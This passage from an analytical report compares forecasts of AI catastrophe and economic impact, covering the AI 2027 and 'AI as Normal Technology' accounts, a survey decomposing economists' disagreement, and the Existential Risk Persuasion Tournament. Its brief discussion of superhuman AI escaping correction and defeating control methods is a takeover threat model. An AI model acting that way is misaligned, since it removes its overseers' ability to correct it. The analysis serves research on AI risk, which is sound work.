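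Carlsmith replies that using fewer premises can hide the number of things that have to happen, and that some events do have many requirements. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He concedes that this check is weak because he had already spent a long time thinking in terms of the original six premises. A better check is to ask people to estimate the overall probability directly as well as the probability of each step, and to have them explain any large difference.

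### Two accounts of what a rising score means

Much of the disagreement about the fourth and fifth premises is about whether correction after a serious failure would be enough to prevent catastrophe. Companies might recall products, governments might pass laws, and customers might stop buying. Nuclear accidents, for example, led countries such as the United States to build fewer reactors. Carlsmith thought this kind of response could be enough, but that it might fail if AI capabilities grew very quickly, for instance because AI systems were doing the research. Two widely read accounts from April 2025 make opposite assumptions about this.

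*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet. In this account, a new capability affects society only after companies turn models into products, users learn to work with them, and organisations and laws adapt. The last stage can take decades. American air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

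A higher benchmark score is weak evidence about the later stages. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor therefore tell readers not to adopt their view because of a disappointing model or abandon it because of a breakthrough. They argue separately that people can control AI systems without first solving alignment, the problem of training AI to act on human values and intentions. A reader could accept that AI will spread slowly and still reject this argument about control.

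*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a different path. Its authors include Lifland, another of Carlsmith's reviewers. In the scenario, AI systems take over programming and then research at the leading AI company. Progress accelerates until the systems far exceed human abilities, about a year after programming is automated. The scenario has two endings, one in which developers slow down and one in which they keep racing. The authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

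In this account, a high score on programming or AI research tasks measures how close the acceleration is. Slow adoption elsewhere offers little protection, because an AI company can use a system on its own research before hospitals, banks or governments have adopted it. Once the system is far more capable than people, institutions that might have corrected a weaker system may be unable to correct this one.

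Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits on AI lie outside the technology, in the need for real-world data and the cost of building and deploying systems, so an AI that improves its own design can't remove them. They say self-improving AI isn't a crux for them, but they also admit that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if such AI arrives. That makes it a crux in the ordinary sense of the word, even if learning whether it will arrive would change their views much less than Kokotajlo's.

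### What the two sides agree on

At a two-day workshop in July 2025, members of both groups looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. They later wrote a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, that lists eleven points of agreement. Both sides expected AI to behave like a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", which they defined as systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can, faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that if people developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the results would not be normal.

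Both expected AI systems to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks, possibly by 2027 or 2028. They also thought AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. Neither result would therefore have done much to resolve their disagreement.

They disagreed about the size of the inference gap. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the benchmarks are poor measures of the work they are supposed to represent, and expected humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The *AI 2027* side agreed that the gap is important but thought it was smaller. They considered some programming and machine learning tests good evidence of how soon AI could automate AI research.

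According to Asterisk, both sides agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI shouldn't control critical systems, that independent auditors should test leading models, and that a secret burst of AI progress would be dangerous. They disagreed about what could replace alignment if it remained unsolved, which in Carlsmith's terms is a disagreement about the later premises. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected other methods of control to fail as systems became superhuman.

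### How both sides responded to 2026

Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, have revised their dates several times. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for automated programming had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

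New measurements were only part of the reason for the April change. After being impressed by a new Anthropic model, Kokotajlo also decided that full automation of programming would require an 80% time horizon of one year rather than three. That is a new judgement about the inference gap, and a sceptic could accept all of METR's measurements without sharing it. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called relying on such a judgement a huge weakness of the method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, because it was unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to automated programming. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies.

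A much larger change followed on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the original scenario. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% under even their most aggressive model.

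Lifland and colleagues all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also called for an industry-wide pause. They responded to evidence as forecasters should, by revising a published forecast under which the result was very improbable. But the result is an estimate for one company, its range is wide, and they couldn't determine why their earlier model had failed.

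On the same day, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the other view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They too expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects on society more than capabilities will. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers, where it has advanced rapidly, and its performance on open-ended work. When they gave leading AI agents open-ended research projects earlier in 2026, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

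In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had argued in May that benchmarks can understate as well as overstate what AI can do in practice, so the test of research papers could have had either result. Narayanan and Kapoor have also shifted their emphasis. They barely discussed self-improving AI in 2025, but measuring progress toward it is now first on their research agenda. Repeated trials of AI on open-ended research would provide direct evidence about the *AI 2027* account, which depends on AI learning to do that work.

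Even a clear answer would leave much of the dispute about Carlsmith's argument unresolved. If the systems in the first premise arrived in 2027 and the reviewers kept their other estimates, Kokotajlo's combined probability would rise from 44% to 57% and Garfinkel's from 0.4% to about 1.4%. Kokotajlo's would still be about 42 times Garfinkel's, down from 107 times.

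## How much of the disagreement is about capabilities

Carlsmith had too few reviewers to show whether experts in general disagree more about how capable AI will become or about what capable AI will do. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) separated these two kinds of disagreement in a larger study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, though they asked about the American economy rather than catastrophe. They concluded that experts disagree mainly about the effects of highly capable AI, and much less about how soon it will arrive.

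### The survey and its scenarios

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours on average. The researchers invited 4,866 experts, and 147 finished. Of these, 69 economists, 27 AI industry professionals and 25 AI policy researchers met the researchers' criteria. The researchers also surveyed 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The economists who took part were less experienced and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave extra weight to the under-represented groups. Weighting can't correct for every difference between the 3% who finished and the rest.

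Participants estimated the probability that a future panel of experts would choose each of three AI scenarios as the best match to the world at the end of 2030.

| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do | Economists' average probability | Economists' median forecast of annual GDP growth, 2025–2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | About half of freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours | 38.6% | 2.0% |
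| Moderate | Nearly all freelance programming jobs of up to five days; taxis that drive themselves anywhere a person could | 47.4% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | Outperform every freelance programmer; do years of research in months or less; run companies as well as highly competent chief executives | 14.0% | 3.3% |

The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as human professionals, not how widely people use it. A forecaster could therefore assume rapid progress and still expect slow adoption to limit its effects. Many economists expected this, pointing out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity.

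Participants forecast economic outcomes such as GDP growth and the labour force participation rate, which is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. For each outcome, they gave an overall forecast and a conditional forecast for each scenario. On some questions they also gave a range, which they thought the outcome had a 10% chance of falling below and a 10% chance of exceeding. A wider range means the person was less certain.

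The researchers asked for these ranges only for the overall forecast and the rapid scenario. From the answers, they worked out what each person must believe about the slow and moderate scenarios, which they had to treat as one.

### Splitting the variance

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. The law of total variance applies whenever data fall into groups:

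total variance = average variance within the groups + variance of the groups' averages

Karger and colleagues illustrate their method with two invented forecasters of GDP growth in 2030.

| Forecaster | Scenario | Probability | Expected growth | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rapid | 40% | 8.0% | 0.9 |
| A | Slow or moderate | 60% | 2.0% | 0.6 |
| B | Rapid | 10% | 6.0% | 0.9 |
| B | Slow or moderate | 90% | 2.4% | 0.6 |

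The total to explain is the variance in the growth rates we would get by choosing A or B at random, choosing a scenario using that person's probabilities, and then drawing a growth rate from that person's forecast for the scenario.

Part of the variance comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty within a scenario. The variance of each person's forecast is 0.81 in the rapid scenario (0.9 squared) and 0.36 otherwise. The two forecasters give rapid progress a 25% chance on average, so this part is 0.25 × 0.81 + 0.75 × 0.36, or about 0.47.

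A and B also disagree about growth within each scenario. In the rapid scenario, A expects 8% and B expects 6%. A's forecast gets four times the weight of B's because A considers the scenario four times as likely. The variance between their forecasts is then 0.64, compared with 0.04 in the other scenario, where they nearly agree. The average of these variances, weighted by the scenarios' 25% and 75% probabilities, is about 0.19.

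The remaining variance is between scenarios. The weighted average forecast is 7.6% with rapid progress and 2.24% without it, a gap of 5.36 percentage points. The variance of two scenario averages is the product of the scenarios' probabilities and the squared gap, which here is 0.25 × 0.75 × 5.36², or about 5.39.

The total is about 6.05, and 89% of it lies between the scenarios, so the method can detect a large effect of AI capabilities when there is one.

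However, most of that 89% isn't disagreement. A gives rapid progress a 40% chance, so A doesn't know which scenario will happen either. Applying the law again separates this uncertainty from the disagreement between A and B:

own uncertainty about the scenario = average of p(1 − p) × gap²

disagreement about the scenario = variance of p × gap²

Here p is a forecaster's probability of rapid progress. The second quantity would be zero if A and B had both said 25%, and the first would be zero if A had been certain of rapid progress and B certain that it wouldn't happen. With their actual answers, each forecaster's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen accounts for 78% of the total variance, and disagreement between them about it accounts for 11%. Disagreement about growth within the scenarios accounts for only 3%.

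### What the experts disagreed about

In economists' forecasts of GDP growth in 2030, 78.7% of the variance came from each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a given scenario, and 16.1% came from disagreement among economists about growth within the same scenario. The remaining 5.2% was variance between scenarios, which included only 0.3% from disagreement about which scenario would happen.

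| Forecast | Own uncertainty within scenarios | Disagreement within scenarios | Own uncertainty about the scenario | Disagreement about the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 8% | 3% | 78% | 11% |
| Economists, GDP growth in 2030 | 78.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| Economists, GDP growth in 2050 | 75.3% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| All experts, labour force participation in 2030 | 84.0% | 13.7% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
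| All experts, labour force participation in 2050 | 44.7% | 51.5% | 3.4% | 0.4% |

Disagreement was greatest for labour force participation in 2050. Among economists and AI experts together, 51.5% of the variance came from disagreement within scenarios and 3.8% from differences between scenarios. About nine tenths of that 3.8% came from people's own uncertainty about the pace of AI.

Experts disagreed about the pace of AI progress. A quarter of economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 16.8% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. But these differences had little effect on their economic forecasts.

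The published shares also imply that economists disagree more about growth if AI progress is rapid. The standard deviation of their individual forecasts for 2030 works out at roughly 0.9 percentage points in the rapid scenario and 0.5 otherwise. If test results convinced all the economists that progress was rapid, and they kept their forecasts for that scenario, they would disagree more about the economy.

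### How well the finding holds up

Disagreement about the pace of AI adds little to disagreement about growth if people expect the pace to have little effect on growth. The variance shares imply that economists' average growth forecast for 2030 was only about one percentage point higher in the rapid scenario than in the others, compared with more than five points in the invented example. Because the formula squares the gap, a gap five times as large has 25 times the effect. If economists had expected rapid progress to add five points of growth, and nothing else had changed, disagreement about pace would have accounted for roughly a third of their total disagreement instead of roughly 2%. The small gap reflects what economists believe, but it could be much larger for another group or outcome.

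The scenarios are also coarse. Economists disagreed most about the probability of the slow scenario, and combining it with the moderate one hides part of that disagreement. The effect on forecasts of growth in 2030 would be largest if half of economists were sure that anything short of rapid progress meant the slow scenario, and half were sure it meant the moderate one. With median growth forecasts of 2.0% and 2.6% for the two scenarios, this would account for less than 4% of the total variance, so most of the 16.1% would remain.

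The rapid scenario is harder to assess because it has no upper limit. One person may imagine AI that barely qualifies while another imagines something far more capable. Their disagreement about growth would then be partly about AI capabilities, although the method counts it as a disagreement about economics. Disagreement within the rapid scenario makes up about 5.6% of the total variance. If all of that were about capabilities, and the extreme case above also held, capabilities would account for slightly more than half of all disagreement about growth in 2030.

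That combination is unlikely. Karger and colleagues read participants' written explanations and found that those who departed from the scenario descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive tasks and slower progress in robotics. Still, the published figures probably understate how much of the disagreement is about capabilities.

The forecasts for 2050 have a more serious problem, because the scenarios describe AI only up to the end of 2030. Two people who assume the same scenario can expect very different AI progress over the following twenty years, and the method counts any resulting disagreement as disagreement about effects. This may partly explain why disagreement within scenarios about labour force participation rises from 13.7% of the variance in 2030 to 51.5% in 2050. The 2030 results are therefore better evidence for the study's main conclusion,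 even though the 2050 result is more striking.

The researchers also had to drop some answers as incoherent. Suppose forecaster A had given the same conditional growth forecasts, but an overall range narrower than about 0.6% to 8.2% around an average of 4.4%. No forecasts for the slow and moderate scenarios could then make A's answers consistent. The people whose forecasts depend most on the pace of AI progress, those who give rapid progress a high probability and expect it to change the economy greatly, are therefore more likely to be excluded.

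The appendix lists 6% to 16% of economists' answers as dropped, depending on the question, but the main text gives a range of 11% to 21%. For AI experts, the appendix gives figures as high as 24% for labour force participation in 2050 and 30% for unemployment that year. The researchers also capped growth forecasts at 10% to limit the influence of extreme answers, and some AI experts expected much more growth than that.

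Two comparisons support the finding without relying on the variance calculation. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-median probability forecast only slightly higher growth than the rest, and the two groups' forecasts overlapped heavily. In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute gave a shorter version of the survey to its regular panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The median economist there gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the figure in the main study. Yet the median forecast of growth in 2030 was 2.5% in both surveys, and the median for the rapid scenario was slightly lower in LEAP, at 3.0% compared with 3.3% in the main study.

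### Cunningham's opposite conclusion

In October 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion about growth forecasts. Karger and colleagues quote his summary: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." In his view, forecasters differ mainly over how fast AI capabilities will improve, and much less over how quickly businesses will adopt AI or how well it can replace human work.

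Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, compared 14 published forecasts of how much AI would add to annual growth. They ranged from 0.07 percentage points, in a 2024 paper by Daron Acemoglu, to about 30 points, in a model from Epoch AI. The forecasts rest on very different assumptions about AI. Acemoglu assumed that 20% of work tasks were exposed to AI and that companies would profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. In Epoch AI's model, AI automates most tasks within two decades.

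In *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (2025), Cunningham criticises most academic forecasts for effectively assuming that AI won't improve. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel made one of these forecasts. They used Acemoglu's approach but read the evidence differently, and their median of 0.68 points a year is nearly ten times his figure. Both forecasts assume roughly today's AI, so economic judgements alone can make a large difference. But the highest forecast is more than 40 times Aghion and Bunel's, and much of that difference comes from assuming far more capable AI.

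Cunningham and Karger's team could both be right, because they studied different things. Published models usually follow one main path for AI each, so comparing them mixes assumptions about AI with assumptions about economics. Karger's team asked the same people to forecast growth under several paths. Their sample also contained few people with views as extreme as Epoch AI's model. Even assuming rapid progress, the median AI expert expected annual growth of 5.3% by 2050, although a quarter expected at least 10%. Karger's team acknowledges that the survey may have missed people with the most extreme beliefs about capabilities.

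For the forecasters in the survey, the evidence favours Karger's conclusion. Cunningham's conclusion is still plausible for the wider public debate, where some people expect AI to automate nearly all work within a few years and others expect it to remain a useful tool.

### Disagreement and uncertainty on the regular panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported a simpler split from LEAP's first three surveys. Across all the questions that let forecasters express uncertainty, 49% of the variation came from each forecaster's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between forecasters. These figures show how much the 339 experts disagreed, but not whether they disagreed about AI or about its effects.

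In Karger's study, disagreement of every kind accounted for only about 16% of the variance in economists' growth forecasts for 2030. This needn't conflict with the LEAP result. LEAP asked about many outcomes with little history, such as the share of new drug revenue from drugs discovered with AI. GDP growth has a long and fairly stable record, which Karger and colleagues displayed prominently beside the question, and seeing it may have drawn people's forecasts together.

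Some of the disagreement on LEAP was clearly about capabilities. A quarter of its experts gave more than an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave less than 30%. An economist who had thought this unlikely should expect more from AI if it happened, but could still leave their forecast of labour force participation almost unchanged.

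### What a similar study of catastrophe would need

Economists expect modest growth because they think companies will adopt AI slowly and shortages of energy and chips will limit its use. These reasons may not apply to catastrophe, since a dangerous system might cause one even if only a single developer or group of attackers used it. Someone could therefore accept every growth forecast in the survey and still think the pace of AI matters greatly for the risk of catastrophe.

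Nobody appears to have published a comparable variance decomposition for AI catastrophe. The nearest work, *Why They Disagree* (2025), classifies points of disagreement in the debate about existential risk. About 37% were about causal models, 25% forecasts, 19% facts and 16% values, and most of the rest were about definitions. This fits the idea that people disagree a great deal about how AI would cause harm. But the paper counts disagreements without measuring how much each one changes people's estimates of the risk, and some of the forecasts may not be about capabilities.

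A study of how much of the disagreement is about capabilities would need to ask each participant how likely each scenario is and how likely the same defined catastrophe would be in it. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey of major risks already asked about catastrophe under slow and rapid progress. Group medians aren't enough, because the calculation depends on which people think both that rapid progress is likely and that it would carry a high risk of catastrophe. The scenarios would also have to cover the whole forecast period, and the sample would need enough people from both sides of the dispute.

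Karger's method would also need changing, because a catastrophe either happens or doesn't. Take two invented forecasters, C and D.

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if progress is rapid | Risk otherwise | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40% | 20% | 5% | 11% |
| D | 10% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.29% |

C's total is 38 times D's. Yet if we applied the original method to whether the catastrophe happens, about 90% of the variance would come from C's and D's own uncertainty within scenarios. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance is very unsure whether it will happen, and that uncertainty adds much more variance than the disagreement between C and D.

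It would be more useful to decompose the gap between their total risks. If C adopted D's probability of rapid progress, C's total would fall from 11% to 6.5%. If C adopted D's conditional risks instead, it would fall to 0.86%. The share of the gap attributed to each change depends on which is made first, because a change in pace alters the total more under C's conditional risks than under D's. Averaging over both orders attributes about 24% of the percentage-point gap to pace and 76% to conditional risks. Researchers who care more about ratios could do the same calculation in log-odds.

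## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022 to test whether debate, with prizes for persuasion, would bring estimates of catastrophic risk closer together. Debate should do this if experts disagree because they haven't heard each other's best arguments. The 169 participants forecast threats from AI, nuclear war, biological pathogens, climate change and other causes. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, though some summaries swap the two figures. Thirty-two of the experts specialised in AI.

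### Stages and payments

Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, with each expert team mixing people from all the fields. In the third stage, the organisers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, and in the fourth, each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage and had to explain them. They wrote more than five million words in total. Everyone answered the questions about existential risk by 2030, 2050 and 2100, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions.

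Nobody can score forecasts for 2100 yet, so the organisers paid bonuses to participants who accurately predicted other participants' forecasts, a skill they called intersubjective accuracy. To reward persuasion, they also gave cash prizes to the people whose teammates voted their comments and explanations the most useful.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that the participants with the highest intersubjective accuracy, meaning those who best predicted other participants' forecasts, gave lower estimates of every risk. This is weak evidence that the risks are low, because someone whose own view is close to the middle of the group can predict the group fairly well by assuming that others agree, whether or not the group is right.

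### How far the estimates moved

The question of whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100 produced some of the clearest shifts in forecasts. Karger gave the median forecasts to Rodriguez and Harris, and the gaps are calculated from those medians.

| AI-caused extinction by 2100 | First private forecast | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts' median | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters' median | 0.5% | 0.38% |
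| Gap in percentage points | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| Experts' median ÷ superforecasters' median | 12 | 7.9 |
| Gap in log-odds | 2.5 | 2.1 |

The gap between the groups halved in percentage points but fell by less than a fifth in log-odds. Both groups' medians fell, and the gap narrowed because the experts' median fell further, not because the superforecasters moved toward the experts. The medians don't show whether individuals within each group came to agree more.

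Even the fall in the experts' estimates may not be due to persuasion. Karger said that news at the time, including more attention to AI safety, could have lowered them. The fall is statistically significant only if the forecasts are independent, which they aren't, because the forecasters had debated in teams for months. According to comments on the announcement, 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out, which could also have shifted the experts' median.

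The tournament's full report, *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023), describes "minimal convergence" across the questions as a whole. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

### AI compared with other risks

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in world population to below 5,000. The final median forecasts for 2100 are below. For each specific risk, the "experts" figure comes from specialists in that risk.

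| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 2.6 | 7.9 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 0.5 | 7.4 |
| Extinction from natural causes | 0.004% | about 0.004% | about 0 | about 1 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 5 | 6 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% | 9.9 | 5.6 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 11 | 2.2 |

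The ratio between specialists' and superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk was almost as large for nuclear war as for AI, although the gap in percentage points was far larger for AI. Nuclear specialists and superforecasters disagreed this much even though nuclear weapons have existed since 1945 and nobody disputes what they can do. This fits the correlation Karger described between beliefs about different risks, and suggests that part of the disagreement about AI isn't specific to AI.

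The two groups agreed about asteroids and other natural dangers, so the experts weren't simply more pessimistic about everything. Karger attributed the agreement to the long record of such events.

Dividing each group's extinction estimate by its catastrophe estimate gives the probability that an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, about 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters, though these are only rough figures because the estimates are medians. They suggest that most of the eightfold difference in extinction risk comes from disagreement about whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all. The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe more likely than an AI one, at 4% according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, but much less likely to end in extinction, at only about 2% by the same calculation.

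The groups were much closer on AI capabilities. The experts expected advanced AI, as defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and the superforecasters expected it by 2060. They differed more about its effects. The experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. The superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of AI extinction risk when told to assume that AGI or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070. Their estimate was still lower than the one the experts gave without that assumption.

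### Why the debate changed so little

One explanation is that participants defended their views instead of looking for the truth. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that people may have searched for evidence that confirmed their existing views, especially on distant questions where they didn't risk being embarrassed by the result. In support, they report that strong proponents of AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. They also found that these proponents overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

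The first of these findings need not indicate a mistake, because someone who expects the danger to come from systems far more capable than today's should make ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for 2100. The second is better evidence of a mistake, because anyone who overestimates how many others share their worry will also overestimate the support for it.

The other explanation is that participants barely took in each other's arguments. The debate covered 59 questions, so participants had to divide their attention between AI extinction and dozens of other topics. They debated in written comments online, and the organisers didn't require people to meet or pick out the points on which a pair disagreed. One participant, commenting on the announcement, recalled waiting more than a week for feedback from a team of about a dozen people, most with anonymous usernames. In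 one exchange that Karger described, an expert cited the estimates in *The Precipice*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, a superforecaster replied that these were one philosopher's opinion, and the discussion got no further.

The most active participants hardly changed their forecasts either, even though they had seen more of the arguments than anyone else. This counts against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because people who feel strongly about a question may also be the most active in debating it. The Forecasting Research Institute followed up with the 2023 adversarial collaboration, in which a smaller group debated only AI risk, in much more depth.

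### What had happened by 2025

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The figures below are the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and QuALITY is a test of reading long texts.

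| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Each of the four results favours the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by a likelihood ratio of 2 to 4. If the results were independent, the combined ratio would be about 65. But all four depended heavily on how quickly language models improved, so the real combined ratio is probably much closer to that of a single result. The results are still good evidence that the experts understood AI progress better than the superforecasters did.

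The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also forecast that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but they were more accurate only about AI.

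The two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, where these rules do well. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule.

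### Why accuracy doesn't settle the dispute

The institute used these scores to check whether the people who forecast the near future best tended to give higher or lower estimates of AI risk. Either pattern would have been a reason to trust the estimates on that side. But the correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their long-range risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

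In a sample of 169 people, chance alone would usually produce a correlation between −0.15 and 0.15, so a strong link between measured accuracy and beliefs about risk would probably have shown up. The correlation was near zero, so neither side can claim that its members have been more accurate so far.

It is much less informative about forecasting skill, because scores on a few dozen questions also depend on luck. Random error in the scores weakens any correlation with them:

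observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from skill. If it were only a quarter, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and belief in high AI risk would show up as 0.15, which is small enough to be mistaken for chance. The real reliability could be higher or lower, but the 38 questions provide less evidence about skill than their number suggests, because results such as the AI benchmark scores tend to rise together. Most participants also answered only some of the short-range questions.

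Many of the questions were also a poor test of the dispute. Karger's team found that the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried made similar short-range forecasts, so their scores can't tell us much about which group is right about 2100. Even among the AI experts, Karger didn't think those who expected faster growth in spending on AI training disagreed much with the rest about risk.

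Skill at short-range forecasting may not carry over to forecasts about 2100. A superforecaster who predicted AI benchmark results badly might still be right that governments would respond well to a dangerous AI system, and none of the resolved benchmark questions tested that.

Some questions that resolve in 2030 should be more useful. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts put the probability at 9% and the superforecasters at 1%. A yes would favour the experts' view by a factor of 9, while a no would favour the superforecasters' view by a factor of only 1.09, since both groups expected it. Either answer would mainly be evidence about the pace of AI.

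### Who chose to take part

About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Worry about AI is unusually common in that community, so critics suspect that the experts' 3% estimate reflects how the organisers recruited them more than what AI researchers in general think. The high dropout rate makes this more plausible, because the experts who stayed may have been especially willing to take unusual ideas seriously.

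Karger replied that the experts' estimates were similar to those in earlier surveys. But those surveys may have had a similar bias, because people worried about AI may be more likely to answer any survey on the subject. Karger also described selection in the opposite direction, since the experts most worried about a risk may have been too busy working on it to spend 50 hours on a tournament. Three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks, and others who felt the same may have ignored the invitation. If selection of this kind was common, the real gap between experts and superforecasters is wider than the tournament found.

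The tie to effective altruism means that the 3% figure doesn't represent AI researchers in general, particularly as it comes from at most 32 people. The tie doesn't prove bias, though, since people can join a community because they already share its concerns.

### How the wording changed the public's answers

A more serious objection is that both groups' estimates may depend heavily on how the question is asked. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, both between the superforecasters' and the experts'. In a follow-up survey, it gave people from the same sample ten examples of known probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to express each risk as "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for AI-caused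 extinction. The AI estimate was 600,000 times lower than in the first survey, whereas the experts' and superforecasters' estimates differed by a factor of eight.

The experiment changed both the examples and the answer format, so it can't show how much each contributed. In later work, the researchers removed the least likely examples and found that several people chose the lowest number still on the list. These people may have been unable to tell small probabilities apart, or may have meant only that the risk was tiny. Either way, neither 5% nor 1 in 15 million is a reliable measure of what the public believes.

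Examples can improve a forecast as well as distort it. When Karger asked Rodriguez how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting, Rodriguez guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, Rodriguez raised the estimate to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000.

By the time of that interview in 2024, nobody had repeated the experiment with the experts or superforecasters. An institute employee, in a personal comment on the announcement, expected a smaller effect because most experts had already thought their views through and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that the effect could be a thousand times smaller and still matter a great deal. Even a tenfold fall would take the experts' estimate from 3% to 0.3%, below the superforecasters' original figure.

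The tournament's results provide a partial reply. Both groups put extinction from natural causes at about 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000, without being prompted to think in such terms. They could evidently give very small numbers when they believed them, so the experts' 3% for AI probably doesn't just mean "almost impossible". Since both groups answered the same question, the wording can explain the gap between them only if it affected one group more than the other. The wording is therefore more a reason to doubt the size of the estimates than the existence of the disagreement.

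*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* accepts forecasting as an academic exercise but objects to governments basing costly decisions on the forecasts. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal describes a survey in which AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

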